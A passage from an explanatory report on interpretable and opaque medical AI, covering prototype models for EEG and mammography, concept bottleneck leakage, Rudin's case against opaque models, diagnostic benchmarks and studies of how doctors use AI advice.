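| **Total** | | **3.0** | **0.0** | **−4.0** |

To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results for all six patterns. Here a seizure gets 95%, periodic discharges on both sides get 5%, and the other four patterns together get less than half a percent. The last step works much like the 2HELPS2B scoring system, except that the points come from resemblance to past cases instead of ticked items.

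At the start of training, the prototypes are lists of numbers that match no recording. Training rewards correct answers, pulls each sample towards a prototype of its own pattern and away from the others, and keeps the prototypes different from one another. At regular intervals, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar real sample, chosen only from 10,641 samples that at least 20 experts had labelled, and then readjusts the weights. Without this replacement, the model could still make predictions but would have no recording to show a doctor. With too few prototypes, the nearest one may not visibly resemble the new case, but with too many, some will be duplicates and the model may fit the training data too closely.

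### What the user sees, and how accurate the model is

ProtoPMed-EEG has three displays. The first is a map that reduces the 1,275 numbers to two dimensions and shows the new sample as a dot among earlier ones. The second is a map that arranges the samples by their pattern scores, with clear cases at the ends of its arms and ambiguous ones in between. The third shows the new sample next to three prototypes, each with its trace, the experts' votes, its similarity, its weight and the points it contributes.

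Barnett and colleagues describe the explanations as having "perfect fidelity" to the model's reasoning. That is true of the final sum, but the user sees something less exact. A flat map cannot preserve all the distances between lists of 1,275 numbers, and three prototypes account for only part of a sum with 45 terms. The feature extractor also remains opaque, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician still has to guess how much the height or spacing of the waves counted towards a similarity score. Because a person can follow only the end of the calculation, a prototype model is interpretable in a weaker sense than a checklist is.

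On the test patients, the model had these AUROCs, each for one pattern against all the others:

| Pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Seizure | 0.87 |
| Periodic discharges, one side | 0.93 |
| Periodic discharges, both sides | 0.96 |
| Slow rhythmic waves, one side | 0.92 |
| Slow rhythmic waves, both sides | 0.93 |
| Other | 0.80 |

The average, weighted by the number of samples, was 0.91. Seizures were rare in the data, so the model would be less useful for detecting them in practice than its figure suggests. The preprint also reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all alarm thresholds. It was 0.92 for periodic discharges on both sides but only 0.25 for seizures.

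The team then collected 1,500 samples from 327 patients at a second hospital, Brigham and Women's, where the average AUROC fell to 0.85. Besides the change of hospital, "Other" made up 60% of the new samples, compared with 22% of the old ones, and ten raters decided the correct answers instead of 124. Still, a drop this large is a reason not to rely on the first figures elsewhere.

### Whether the matches look alike to an expert

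A prototype explanation works only if cases that are close together inside the network also look alike to the doctor. *ProtoPNet*, which introduced this type of model in 2019, compared parts of bird photographs. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that specially crafted noise, or just JPEG compression artifacts, could cause it to produce incoherent matches.

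Later work found the same gap without any tampering. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on models that match parts of an input. In one case it describes, a network gave similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.99 to parts of bird photographs that may look quite different to a person. Even a good match doesn't show whether shape, colour or texture mattered. Some designers now show several examples of each prototype so that the user can look for what they have in common, and one model separates out colour. These approaches narrow down what a prototype could mean, but the user still has to infer the rest.

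For ProtoPMed-EEG, the evidence on this point is indirect. For each test sample, the team found the ten nearest neighbours inside the network and counted how many had the same label. On average 71% did, compared with 65% for the opaque network that ProtoPMed-EEG started from, but for seizures the share was only 31%. A shared label is also a weak test of resemblance, since two seizures can look very different. One clinician in the team's user study wrote that the model seemed to struggle most with finding comparable EEGs.

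A more direct test asks experts to judge the matches. Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, did so for models that detect the isolated spikes and sharp waves that earn a point in 2HELPS2B. Four neurologists and one trainee specialist in EEG looked at 100 recordings with clear spikes. For each, they ranked four possible matches without knowing where the matches came from. One was a random recording with the same label, and the others were the top choices of three models:

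| Source of the match | How often experts ranked it first |
|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 47% |
| Deep kNN, an earlier nearest-neighbour method | 37% |
| Random recording with the same label | 10% |
| Plain prototype network | 5% |

The plain prototype network detected spikes with an AUROC of 0.866, yet experts preferred its match half as often as a random one. A hospital that chose the model for its accuracy would have been wrong to assume that its explanations were equally good.

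The team built ProtoEEG-kNN to address this problem. Its predecessor, *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023), compared whole recordings but mixed all the channels together, so it couldn't show which part of the head a match depended on. The new model keeps the 37 channels separate. For each channel, it combines the network's similarity score with three measures that a person can check: the range of the voltages, their variance, and the mix of frequencies. It then weights each channel by blanking out all the others and recording how strongly the network still indicates a spike.

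The other change is to use all 12,411 training recordings as prototypes after training, instead of a small set, because spikes vary too much for a few examples to cover. For each new recording, the model finds the ten most similar training recordings and averages their labels. Each label is the share of eight specialists who marked a spike, and they disagreed on 81% of the recordings. If the ten labels average 0.7, the model predicts that 70% of specialists would mark a spike. The AUROC rose only slightly, to 0.876, but the share of the variation in the specialists' votes that the model accounts for (*R*²) rose from 0.21 to 0.53.

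It is less clear how much the channel weights and the three extra measures contributed. Without them, the AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.885. Tang and colleagues say that these additions produce much closer matches, but they support this only with example recordings, and the experts did not rank the version without them. The approach is also less interpretable globally. A neurologist could look through all 45 prototypes of ProtoPMed-EEG before agreeing to use it, but could not realistically look through 12,411 recordings. One reviewer, in the paper's published reviews, objected to the storage and computation needed to keep and compare every training case, and to the lack of any test on data from elsewhere. A model that relies on retrieving past patients' recordings may need a new collection of them at each hospital.

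### Matching the right part of an image

A match can also look convincing but rest on the wrong evidence. Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues encountered this when they used ProtoPNet to classify the margin (edge) of breast lesions as circumscribed (sharply defined), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with thin lines radiating outwards, a common sign of cancer). The model was accurate on validation images, but it relied on regions that had nothing to do with the margin.

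Their own model, IAIA-BL, divides the network's features into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and compares each patch with 11 prototypes, which are also patches from real mammograms. The similarity of a patch to a prototype is

*s* = log[(*d* + 1)/(*d* + ε)],

where *d* is the squared distance between their lists of features and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, and one of 0.01 gives 4.6. ProtoPNet kept only the best patch for each prototype. IAIA-BL averages the best nine, which makes training more stable and lets a feature count if it appears at several points along the margin.

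A radiologist marked the important parts of the margin on just 30 images to stop the model from using irrelevant regions. Training penalised any prototype that responded strongly outside the marks, or that responded to a lesion of another type. In the finished model, 94% of the most strongly matching area lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for ProtoPNet. The AUROC for margin type also rose from 0.91 to 0.95, although the test set had only 78 images and the confidence intervals overlap. On a stricter measure, only 41% of the matching area lay on the part of the margin that the radiologist had marked, up from 24%.

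*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways to deal with such shortcuts, including cropping the image to the relevant region and setting the weight of a suspicious prototype to zero. It also describes a problem that none of these remedies fully solves. In a deep network, the features of one patch depend on a much larger area of the image, so the box on the screen may leave out pixels that produced the match. A faithful explanation requires a feature extractor that computes each patch's features only from the pixels inside it.

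Few teams check. Of the 101 main papers on medical images that Le and colleagues analysed, 26 offer explanations by similar parts or cases, and only four of those test whether the explanations are faithful, for instance by removing the matched region to see if the prediction changes. Many of the other 75 use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from few examples, so the telling figure is four out of 26. (The survey leaves out signals such as EEG.)

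### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model avoids the question of what a match means by giving the intermediate results names. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, write the general form in three steps:

*z* = *g*(*x*), *c* = *h*(*z*), *ŷ* = *f*(*c*).

The feature extractor *g* turns the image *x* into a list of unnamed features *z*. A second part, *h*, turns these into concept scores *c*, such as "spiculated margin" or "irregular shape". The last part, *f*, often a simple weighted sum, makes the prediction *ŷ* from the concept scores alone, which is why they are called a "bottleneck". Training *h* usually requires experts to label the concepts on thousands of images, which is the design's main drawback.

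IAIA-BL is close to this form, because it predicts cancer only from its three margin scores:

*m* = −16 × circumscribed − 10 × indistinct + 6 × spiculated,

probability of cancer = 1/(1 + e^(−(*m* − 155)/100)).

This lets a radiologist correct the model partway through its calculation. Suppose, with invented scores, that the model gives a lesion 15 for circumscribed, −5 for indistinct and −15 for spiculated. Then *m* = −240 + 50 − 90 = −280, and the probability of cancer is 1.3%. Doctors recommend a biopsy above 2%, so this patient would not get one. But the radiologist sees fine lines radiating from the edge, which the model has missed, and swaps the scores for circumscribed and spiculated. Now *m* = 240 + 50 + 90 = 380, and the probability is 90%. The correction requires no retraining and affects only this patient, whereas editing a curve in an additive model affects every patient.

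In this example, a radiologist knows what "spiculated" means but not what a score of 15 means, so the software has to translate a correction into the model's scale. This is easier if each concept has a yes-or-no value.

Post-hoc concept explanations don't allow such corrections. Storås and colleagues tried one method that tests whether the concept "polyp" matters to a trained network that detects abnormalities in the gut, but the network doesn't compute its prediction from a score for "polyp".

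An expert's correction is only as reliable as the expert's own reading. In three earlier studies, radiologists agreed with one another about margins with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.65, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. IAIA-BL agreed with its radiologist at 0.74, but the same radiologist had labelled the margins in the training data, so the model had partly learned one person's judgement. Another radiologist who overrules the model may be correcting an error or may classify margins differently.

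Features other than the margin also matter. IAIA-BL predicted cancer from its three scores with an AUROC of 0.84 on 75 test images. Radiologists who estimated the probability themselves reached 0.91, though they had more information than the model. Correcting the listed concepts cannot supply important information that the list leaves out.

### Leakage

Designers can avoid this loss of information by letting the concept scores encode more than the named concepts, and a network may also learn to do this without anyone intending it. This is called leakage. Suppose a model gives a spiculated lesion a score of 0.95 if other signs in the image point to cancer and 0.75 if they don't. Both scores mean "spiculated", so the model is right about the concept in either case. But the final step can use the difference to predict cancer from signs missing from the explanation. When a radiologist confirms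 the finding by setting the score to 1, this extra information is lost and the prediction may get worse. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that classifies people as male or female encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Checking the accuracy of the concepts does not reveal leakage, so researchers have developed separate measures. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes one based on information theory. For each concept, it compares the predicted score *c* with the true label *c**:

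leakage = *I*(*c*; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c**; *y*)/*H*(*y*).

*H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the final answer *y* before anyone knows the concept, and *I* is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. If the concept's true label removes 20% of the uncertainty and its predicted score removes 30%, the leakage is 0.10. Alshami and colleagues count negative values as zero. Not all leakage in this sense is suspicious. A score that reflects how pronounced the spicules are also contains more information than a yes-or-no label, and a radiologist might welcome it.

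The clearest evidence of leakage comes from PartImageNet, a set of everyday photographs with 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, all of them parts of objects. Alshami and colleagues found that a model given the true concept labels could identify the right class only about 12% of the time, while models that predicted the concepts as graded scores were right 71% to 75% of the time. The concepts cannot account for most of that accuracy, so the scores must have contained much other information about the image.

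The simplest defence is to force every concept to be yes or no. Such models leaked almost nothing, but their accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Images | Yes/no concepts | Graded concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% |
| Object parts (PartImageNet) | 9–10% | 71–75% |
| Object parts (Pascal-Part) | 52–70% | 80–83% |

The restriction barely reduced accuracy on the bird photographs, whose concepts describe the species well. It removed nearly all of the accuracy on PartImageNet, where most of the accuracy had not come from the concepts. Accuracy also fell on Pascal-Part, even though it has four concepts for every class, which may be because yes/no models are harder to train.

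IAIA-BL instead finishes training the margin scores before training the step that predicts cancer, and does not update the scores afterwards. Because the cancer labels never influence the margin scores, training does not push hidden information into them, though a graded score can still contain some by accident.

A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on artificial data, with one training run each. The standard concept bottleneck model had a leakage of 0.05, and two designs with richer representations of each concept had about 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth had only 0.002, because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

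A model can also predict concepts correctly for the wrong reasons. Alshami and colleagues tested models trained on birds with artificial images in which one attribute of a species had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, less often than chance, although nearly all of them had identified concepts in ordinary photographs with at least 95% accuracy. They had probably learned which attributes go with each species instead of detecting each attribute separately. A medical model with the same flaw would recognise a typical case of a disease and fill in the usual findings. It would be least reliable for unusual patients, whose findings a doctor has the most reason to check.

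## Accuracy tests: interpretable models against opaque ones

Whole-number points, separate curves and named concepts restrict what a model can learn, so many developers expect an interpretable model to predict less well than an opaque one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, illustrated this expectation with a chart in which accuracy falls steadily as explainability rises. Rudin points out that the chart's axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. She calls the general trade-off a myth. Much of the case for interpretable decision aids depends on whether she is right.

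### Rudin's argument

Her case against opaque models in high-stakes decisions runs roughly as follows:

1. A post-hoc explanation cannot match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
2. On most datasets, many different models are almost equally accurate, and at least one of them is probably interpretable.
3. If an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one, people should use the interpretable one for high-stakes decisions. Anyone who wants to use an opaque model therefore has to show that no such alternative exists.

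The claim about explanations is nearly true by definition, because Rudin treats an explanation as a second model that imitates the first. The size of the mismatch between the two models and the harm it does are empirical questions. Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, a user can't trust any of them. That seems too strong, since doctors use plenty of tests that are wrong a tenth of the time. But doctors usually know a test's error rate, whereas someone reading an explanation rarely knows how often such explanations are wrong.

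The claim about equally accurate models is the Rashomon set argument, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is at most ε above that of the best known model:

error(*f*) ≤ error(best) + ε.

A finite dataset cannot identify one best model. If very different methods, such as random forests and neural networks, reach similar accuracy on the same data, the set of models with about that accuracy is probably large and varied. Such a set probably contains some functions that a simpler function can approximate well, and that simpler function may also belong to the set. The two breast-lesion scores, which use different items but have nearly the same AUROC, are a small example.

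Each "probably" here is an empirical claim, and Rudin presents the argument as a theory to test. The answer also depends on ε, the loss in AUROC that the developer accepts. A point score may qualify if ε is 0.02 but not if it is 0.005. Even if a good interpretable model exists, finding it can be very hard.

The third step is a value judgement. Rudin suggests making it a rule that nobody may deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. She concedes that the stricter rule, applied too broadly, could drive companies out of useful work, because a company that charges for each prediction has little to sell once the model is public.

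### Tests on tabular data

Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS with three rules found by CORELS, a program that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. The rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules and COMPAS had similar rates of true and false positives. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

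However, COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, and it may not be especially complicated. The comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret tool, but a weak test of whether complex models predict better. A 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO was a more direct test. FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead submitted an interpretable additive model and won a prize. According to Rudin, the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on these data.

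An advocate chose both examples. A more recent comparison is a by-product of research on explanation methods. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) trained four kinds of opaque model on 13 public datasets, eight of which have a yes-or-no outcome. They also fitted an additive model and a linear model directly to the data. Finally, they tried to rebuild each opaque model from its explanations. For SHAP, they averaged the credit each input received at each of its values, which gave one curve per input, and then added up the curves.

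| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

The opaque models were slightly better. The gap of 0.017 may understate their advantage, because a developer would pick the best opaque model for each dataset rather than accept the average of four. It may also overstate their advantage, because the additive model had no terms for pairs of inputs, which an explainable boosting machine can include. The AUROC figures come from the eight datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, which have only 270 to 5,404 rows each. Three of them are medical, and the others cover such things as spam, wine and speech sounds. Selbæk and Hammer also left out datasets made up mostly of yes-or-no inputs, so their results do not readily apply to checklists like 2HELPS2B.

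### What a gap of 0.017 means in practice

In 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative case, the opaque models would score the positive case higher 917 times and the additive model 900 times. We can estimate what this means for patients if we assume that the scores of ill and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill, and sets each model's threshold so that 90 healthy patients trigger a false alarm. The opaque model would then find 75 of the ill patients and the additive model 70. Lowering the additive model's threshold to find 75 as well would cause about 25 more false alarms.

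How much that matters depends on the decision. Missing five more patients with sepsis could lead to deaths. If a false alarm only means a few more hours of EEG, it may be reasonable to accept 25 more false alarms in exchange for a model that staff can check.

ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUROC fell by 0.06 when it moved to a second hospital, more than three times this gap. Rudin also objects to comparing models on a fixed dataset, because developers can improve the data once they understand a model's mistakes. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. Fixing these improved the predictions significantly, though she gives no figure.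 The problem with the asthma term in the pneumonia model was also found by interpreting the model.

### Images and signals

Rudin reports that prototype networks for images had so far been about as accurate as the opaque networks they were derived from. ProtoPMed-EEG did better than its opaque counterpart. But these models keep most of the opaque network as a feature extractor, so it isn't surprising that they retain most of its accuracy.

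Concept bottleneck models with yes-or-no concepts are a harder test, because the final step uses only the named concepts. Compared with graded versions, they lost little accuracy on bird photographs but most of it on PartImageNet, where the 40 concepts are not enough to distinguish the 158 classes. How much accuracy an interpretable image model loses therefore seems to depend on whether the experts' vocabulary covers what the task requires. If it doesn't, further searching won't find an accurate model that uses only those concepts.

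### The case for opaque models

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that tested accuracy matters more than explanation. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the dispute, found no consensus, and identified London as a figurehead of one side. In the passages they quote, London says that few causal mechanisms in medicine are understood and that opaque decisions are commonplace. He writes that rigorous testing is often a better guide than theories about why a treatment works. Others add that doctors prescribe paracetamol and metformin without fully knowing how they work. London also stresses that when a test is less accurate, some patients fall ill or die unnecessarily. On this view, the doctor's wish to understand the model harms the five extra patients whom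 the model misses.

This argument is powerful when the opaque model really is more accurate. It gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when the accuracies are equal, which is the only case Rudin's rule covers. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how often opaque models are more accurate, and the rest is about how much accuracy, if any, is worth giving up for a model that people can check.

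The comparisons above also fall short of London's standard, because they measure how well models fit past records, whereas a drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug. The pneumonia models predicted low risk for asthmatics, which fit the records but would have endangered patients. An opaque model would need a trial with patients to have the kind of support that paracetamol has.

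Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen add that drug results carry over to new settings better than model results. They describe a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor can compare a patient with the population in the training data without an explanation of each prediction, and that a model with a plausible explanation can still fail in a new setting. Blackman and Veerapen are right about this example, since poor lighting would also prevent an interpretable model from grading the images.

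Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model but argue that they are still useful, just as scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false. A doctor who can predict how the output would change with a different input understands something useful about the system, even if the explanation isn't the actual calculation. Hatherley and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations improved this ability and another in which heat maps helped radiologists tell correct predictions from wrong ones. They also see a double standard, because doctors rely on colleagues' explanations even though experts' explanations often fail to match how they reached their judgements. An explanation can also help a doctor justify a decision, particularly alongside information about how reliable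 the model is and who built it.

Their defence mostly compares an opaque model that has explanations with the same model without them, while Rudin compares it with an interpretable model of equal accuracy, so both sides could be right. A hospital might do best to choose such an interpretable model where one exists and to add explanations to an opaque model where none does. The point about human experts is less persuasive. Dawes's work suggests that experts weigh evidence poorly, which is a reason to check their explanations more carefully rather than to check a model's explanations less carefully.

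### How far explanation methods can be trusted

Selbæk and Hammer tested how closely SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots approximate the same opaque models. Partial dependence plots show a model's average prediction as one input changes. For each method, they measured how much of the variation in the opaque models' predictions the rebuilt predictor reproduced on new cases. The figure was 80% for SHAP, 70% for partial dependence plots and 54% for LIME. Rescaling LIME's curves raised its figure to 76%, so the original curves matched much of the shape of the effects but got their size wrong.

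The best method also depended on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the inputs are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. SHAP was slightly worse on artificial data of this kind, as expected from the proof, but clearly better on the real datasets, where inputs are correlated.

For any single patient, SHAP's credits add up exactly to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. Much of the shortfall in SHAP's 80% arises because the same blood pressure can receive a different credit in another patient, depending on the other inputs. A doctor therefore can't safely apply what one patient's list shows to another patient. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the opaque models' remaining advantage over additive ones to these interactions between inputs. If they are right, the separate curves leave out what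 makes the opaque model more accurate.

Users have trouble telling a good explanation from a bad one. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and tested whether standard quality measures detected the damage. One common measure, infidelity, failed to detect an explanation whose values they had shuffled, and two others gave the damaged version a better score. Hatherley and colleagues themselves cite a study in which explanation methods produced reassuring results for untrained models. Rudin shows heat maps that look almost the same whether they explain why a picture contains a husky or why it contains a flute.

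Rudin describes a network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on some images and indicated the type of machine. She writes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem, which concedes some value to the methods she criticises. But Hatherley and colleagues cite later work suggesting that explanations can miss such shortcuts. That study's title suggests this is especially likely when nobody knows what to look for.

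Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About three-quarters said that the methods had helped at least moderately, but 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Almost a quarter either had not tested whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. The sample is small and probably over-represents people who like these methods, which makes the lack of checking more worrying.

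### General AI systems

In October 2026, Microsoft published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that uses general-purpose language models to diagnose patients. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes how it works. A coordinating program has the AI act as a panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask about the patient's history and which examination findings matter. It then orders tests, updates its hypotheses as results arrive, and orders more tests if needed.

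The test used simulated cases, 304 of them difficult ones from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money still reached 81% on the complex cases. The physicians were generalists who worked alone, while hospitals normally send such cases to specialists or teams. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and that Microsoft's coordinating program added a further gain. The result fits with an earlier study,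 covered in April by Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), in which an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency department cases.

These results seriously challenge Rudin's claim that she had not found a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but they acknowledge that large language models have no known interpretable equivalent. They also classify a language model's written reasoning as a post-hoc explanation. A doctor could read the simulated panel's discussion and still not know whether it matches the calculation behind the diagnosis. For open-ended diagnosis, the Rashomon argument gives only a reason to hope that someone will find an equally good interpretable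 model.

MAI-DxO's results are less relevant to narrow tasks, because the reported comparisons are with physicians and other AI systems, not with an interpretable model built for one field. Its 83% also cannot be compared with 2HELPS2B's AUROC of 0.80, because naming one disease out of thousands is a different task from estimating seizure risk. A direct test would give both systems the same EEG findings and patient histories, then compare how well they rank patients and how accurate their stated risks are. The general system might well do better, since it could use parts of the record that the checklist ignores. If its AUROC were only 0.01 or 0.02 higher, the hospital would have to weigh that gain against the loss of interpretability, as with any other opaque model.

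### From the model's accuracy to the expert's decision

A benchmark scores a model's output without measuring how a person uses it. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the expert followed the model on three-quarters of the 20 cases that only the model had right. Suppose an opaque model is right on two more cases that the expert gets wrong. If the expert follows good advice at the same rate, the expert gains 1.5 correct decisions. If the expert kept the original model but followed its good advice 85% of the time instead of 75%, the gain would be two. A modest change in the expert's behaviour can therefore matter more than a difference in accuracy that would determine which model ranks higher on a benchmark. Machine learning researchers seldom measure this behaviour. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences, and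 only 11% included a study with users.

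## How the work is divided between model and expert

How well experts use advice may depend on when they see it and what they have to do first. The model's prediction can appear with the case or only after the expert has answered. The model can also decide some cases without an expert, supply evidence instead of an answer, or be one of several models the expert consults.

An invented case shows how some of these arrangements differ. A man of 30 has collapsed in a queue. According to a friend, he went pale, his arms and legs jerked, and he was clear-headed again within a minute. A neurologist has to decide between an epileptic seizure, a faint and a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause. Her hospital uses a naive Bayes model, which stores how often each finding occurs with each cause:

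| Finding | Epileptic seizure | Faint | Psychogenic seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pale beforehand | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Jerking limbs | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Clear-headed within a minute | 10% | 70% | 40% |

The model treats the findings as independent once the cause is known, so it multiplies the percentages in each column. The products are 0.009, 0.126 and 0.024. If the three causes are equally common, dividing each product by their sum gives 6% for an epileptic seizure, 79% for a faint and 15% for a psychogenic seizure. The model is interpretable because the neurologist could redo this calculation by hand.

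### Advice shown with the case

In the usual arrangement, the neurologist reads the notes and the prediction, "faint, 79%", on the same screen and then decides. The screen also shows the table, so she can see that the prediction is based on the pallor and the quick recovery.

This takes little time, but she may anchor on the prediction, which means starting from it and adjusting too little. An interpretable model shows her which findings matter, but she may still not check them. Here, two of the three findings fit a faint, so she has little reason to ask whether the friend really saw how fast the man recovered.

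Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured how much advice of this kind can mislead people. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time and gave reasons for its suggested replacements. Participants who saw the suggestion immediately were right on 56% of meals, and those without AI on 42%. But on the meals where the suggestion was wrong, they were right only 8% of the time, compared with 49% for those without AI.

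### The expert commits first

The neurologist first sees only the notes. She enters "epileptic seizure" because the jerking stood out to her, and the program stores her answer. The program then shows her the model's prediction, and she confirms or changes her diagnosis.

The disagreement gives her a reason to study the table. Jerking favours epilepsy over a faint by three to one, but the pallor favours a faint by six to one and the quick recovery by seven to one. To keep her diagnosis, she would have to doubt at least one of those two findings. With an opaque model, she would have seen only that its diagnosis differed from hers. But she may also defend her first answer because she has already given it.

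Buçinca and colleagues tested this arrangement as one of three kinds of "cognitive forcing", steps that make people think before they accept advice. One group answered before seeing the suggestion, another waited 30 seconds for it, and a third saw it only after clicking a button.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
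| Right ingredient, suggestion wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall performance, so participants must have lost about as much on the correct suggestions as they gained on the wrong ones. The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so a short delay may work as well as having people commit to an answer first. The participants were laypeople, and no interpretable model was involved. Every group that received AI suggestions also saw reasons for them, so the experiment doesn't show what the reasons added.

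Experiments with doctors have tended to favour showing the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4, an opaque language model. In one group, the doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. In the other, they answered with the help of ordinary references, pasted their answers into the program, read its analysis and then revised or kept what they had written. The program could also show both groups a comparison of the two sets of diagnoses, with a critique of each. Physicians who did not know where the answers came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence and the proposed next steps:

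| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. The AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither group did better than the AI alone. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's first answers, so that group's improvement includes whatever the doctors would have gained from looking at the case again.

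In *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) found a much larger effect among 44 doctors who read electrocardiograms. A simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Less experienced readers were right 45% of the time alone, 63% when they answered before seeing the advice and 83% when they saw it first. For experts, the figures were 66%, 68% and 82%. In a second experiment, 12 radiologists read knee scans, and the order made little difference when the advice came without a heat map. Specialists were right 84% of the time when they answered first and 81% when they saw the advice first, while subspecialists were right 85% of the time either way.

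The results are probably mixed because people who commit first keep their own answer more often, whether or not it is right. This should help when the expert is more accurate than the model and hurt when the model is more accurate. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than the unaided doctors, and the ECG advice was also more accurate than the readers. The knee advice was right 80% of the time, about as often as the radiologists, and the order mattered least there. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study with veterinary radiologists, also seems to fit. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites it as evidence that experts who answer first use AI advice less, even when the AI is more accurate.

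This doesn't fully explain the ECG result, because the readers who saw the advice first did better than the AI. Even if the less experienced readers had followed every correct suggestion, they would have had to be right on 43% of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. That is close to their 45% without help, so they would have needed almost perfect judgement about when to follow the AI. Cabitza and colleagues did not measure how well the AI-first group performed unaided, so that group may have been better at reading ECGs to begin with.

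The AI can also be influenced by the doctor's answer if the doctor goes first, which makes its second opinion less valuable. Everett and colleagues told GPT-4 to ignore the doctor's diagnoses when it analysed a case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list still included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

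The neurologist's naive Bayes model has no input for her opinion, but her opinion can still affect the prediction if she enters the findings herself. For example, a specialist who already suspects seizures may be more likely to tick a doubtful item on 2HELPS2B. To avoid this, someone else could code the findings, or the specialist could code them before forming a diagnosis.

### The model passes some cases on

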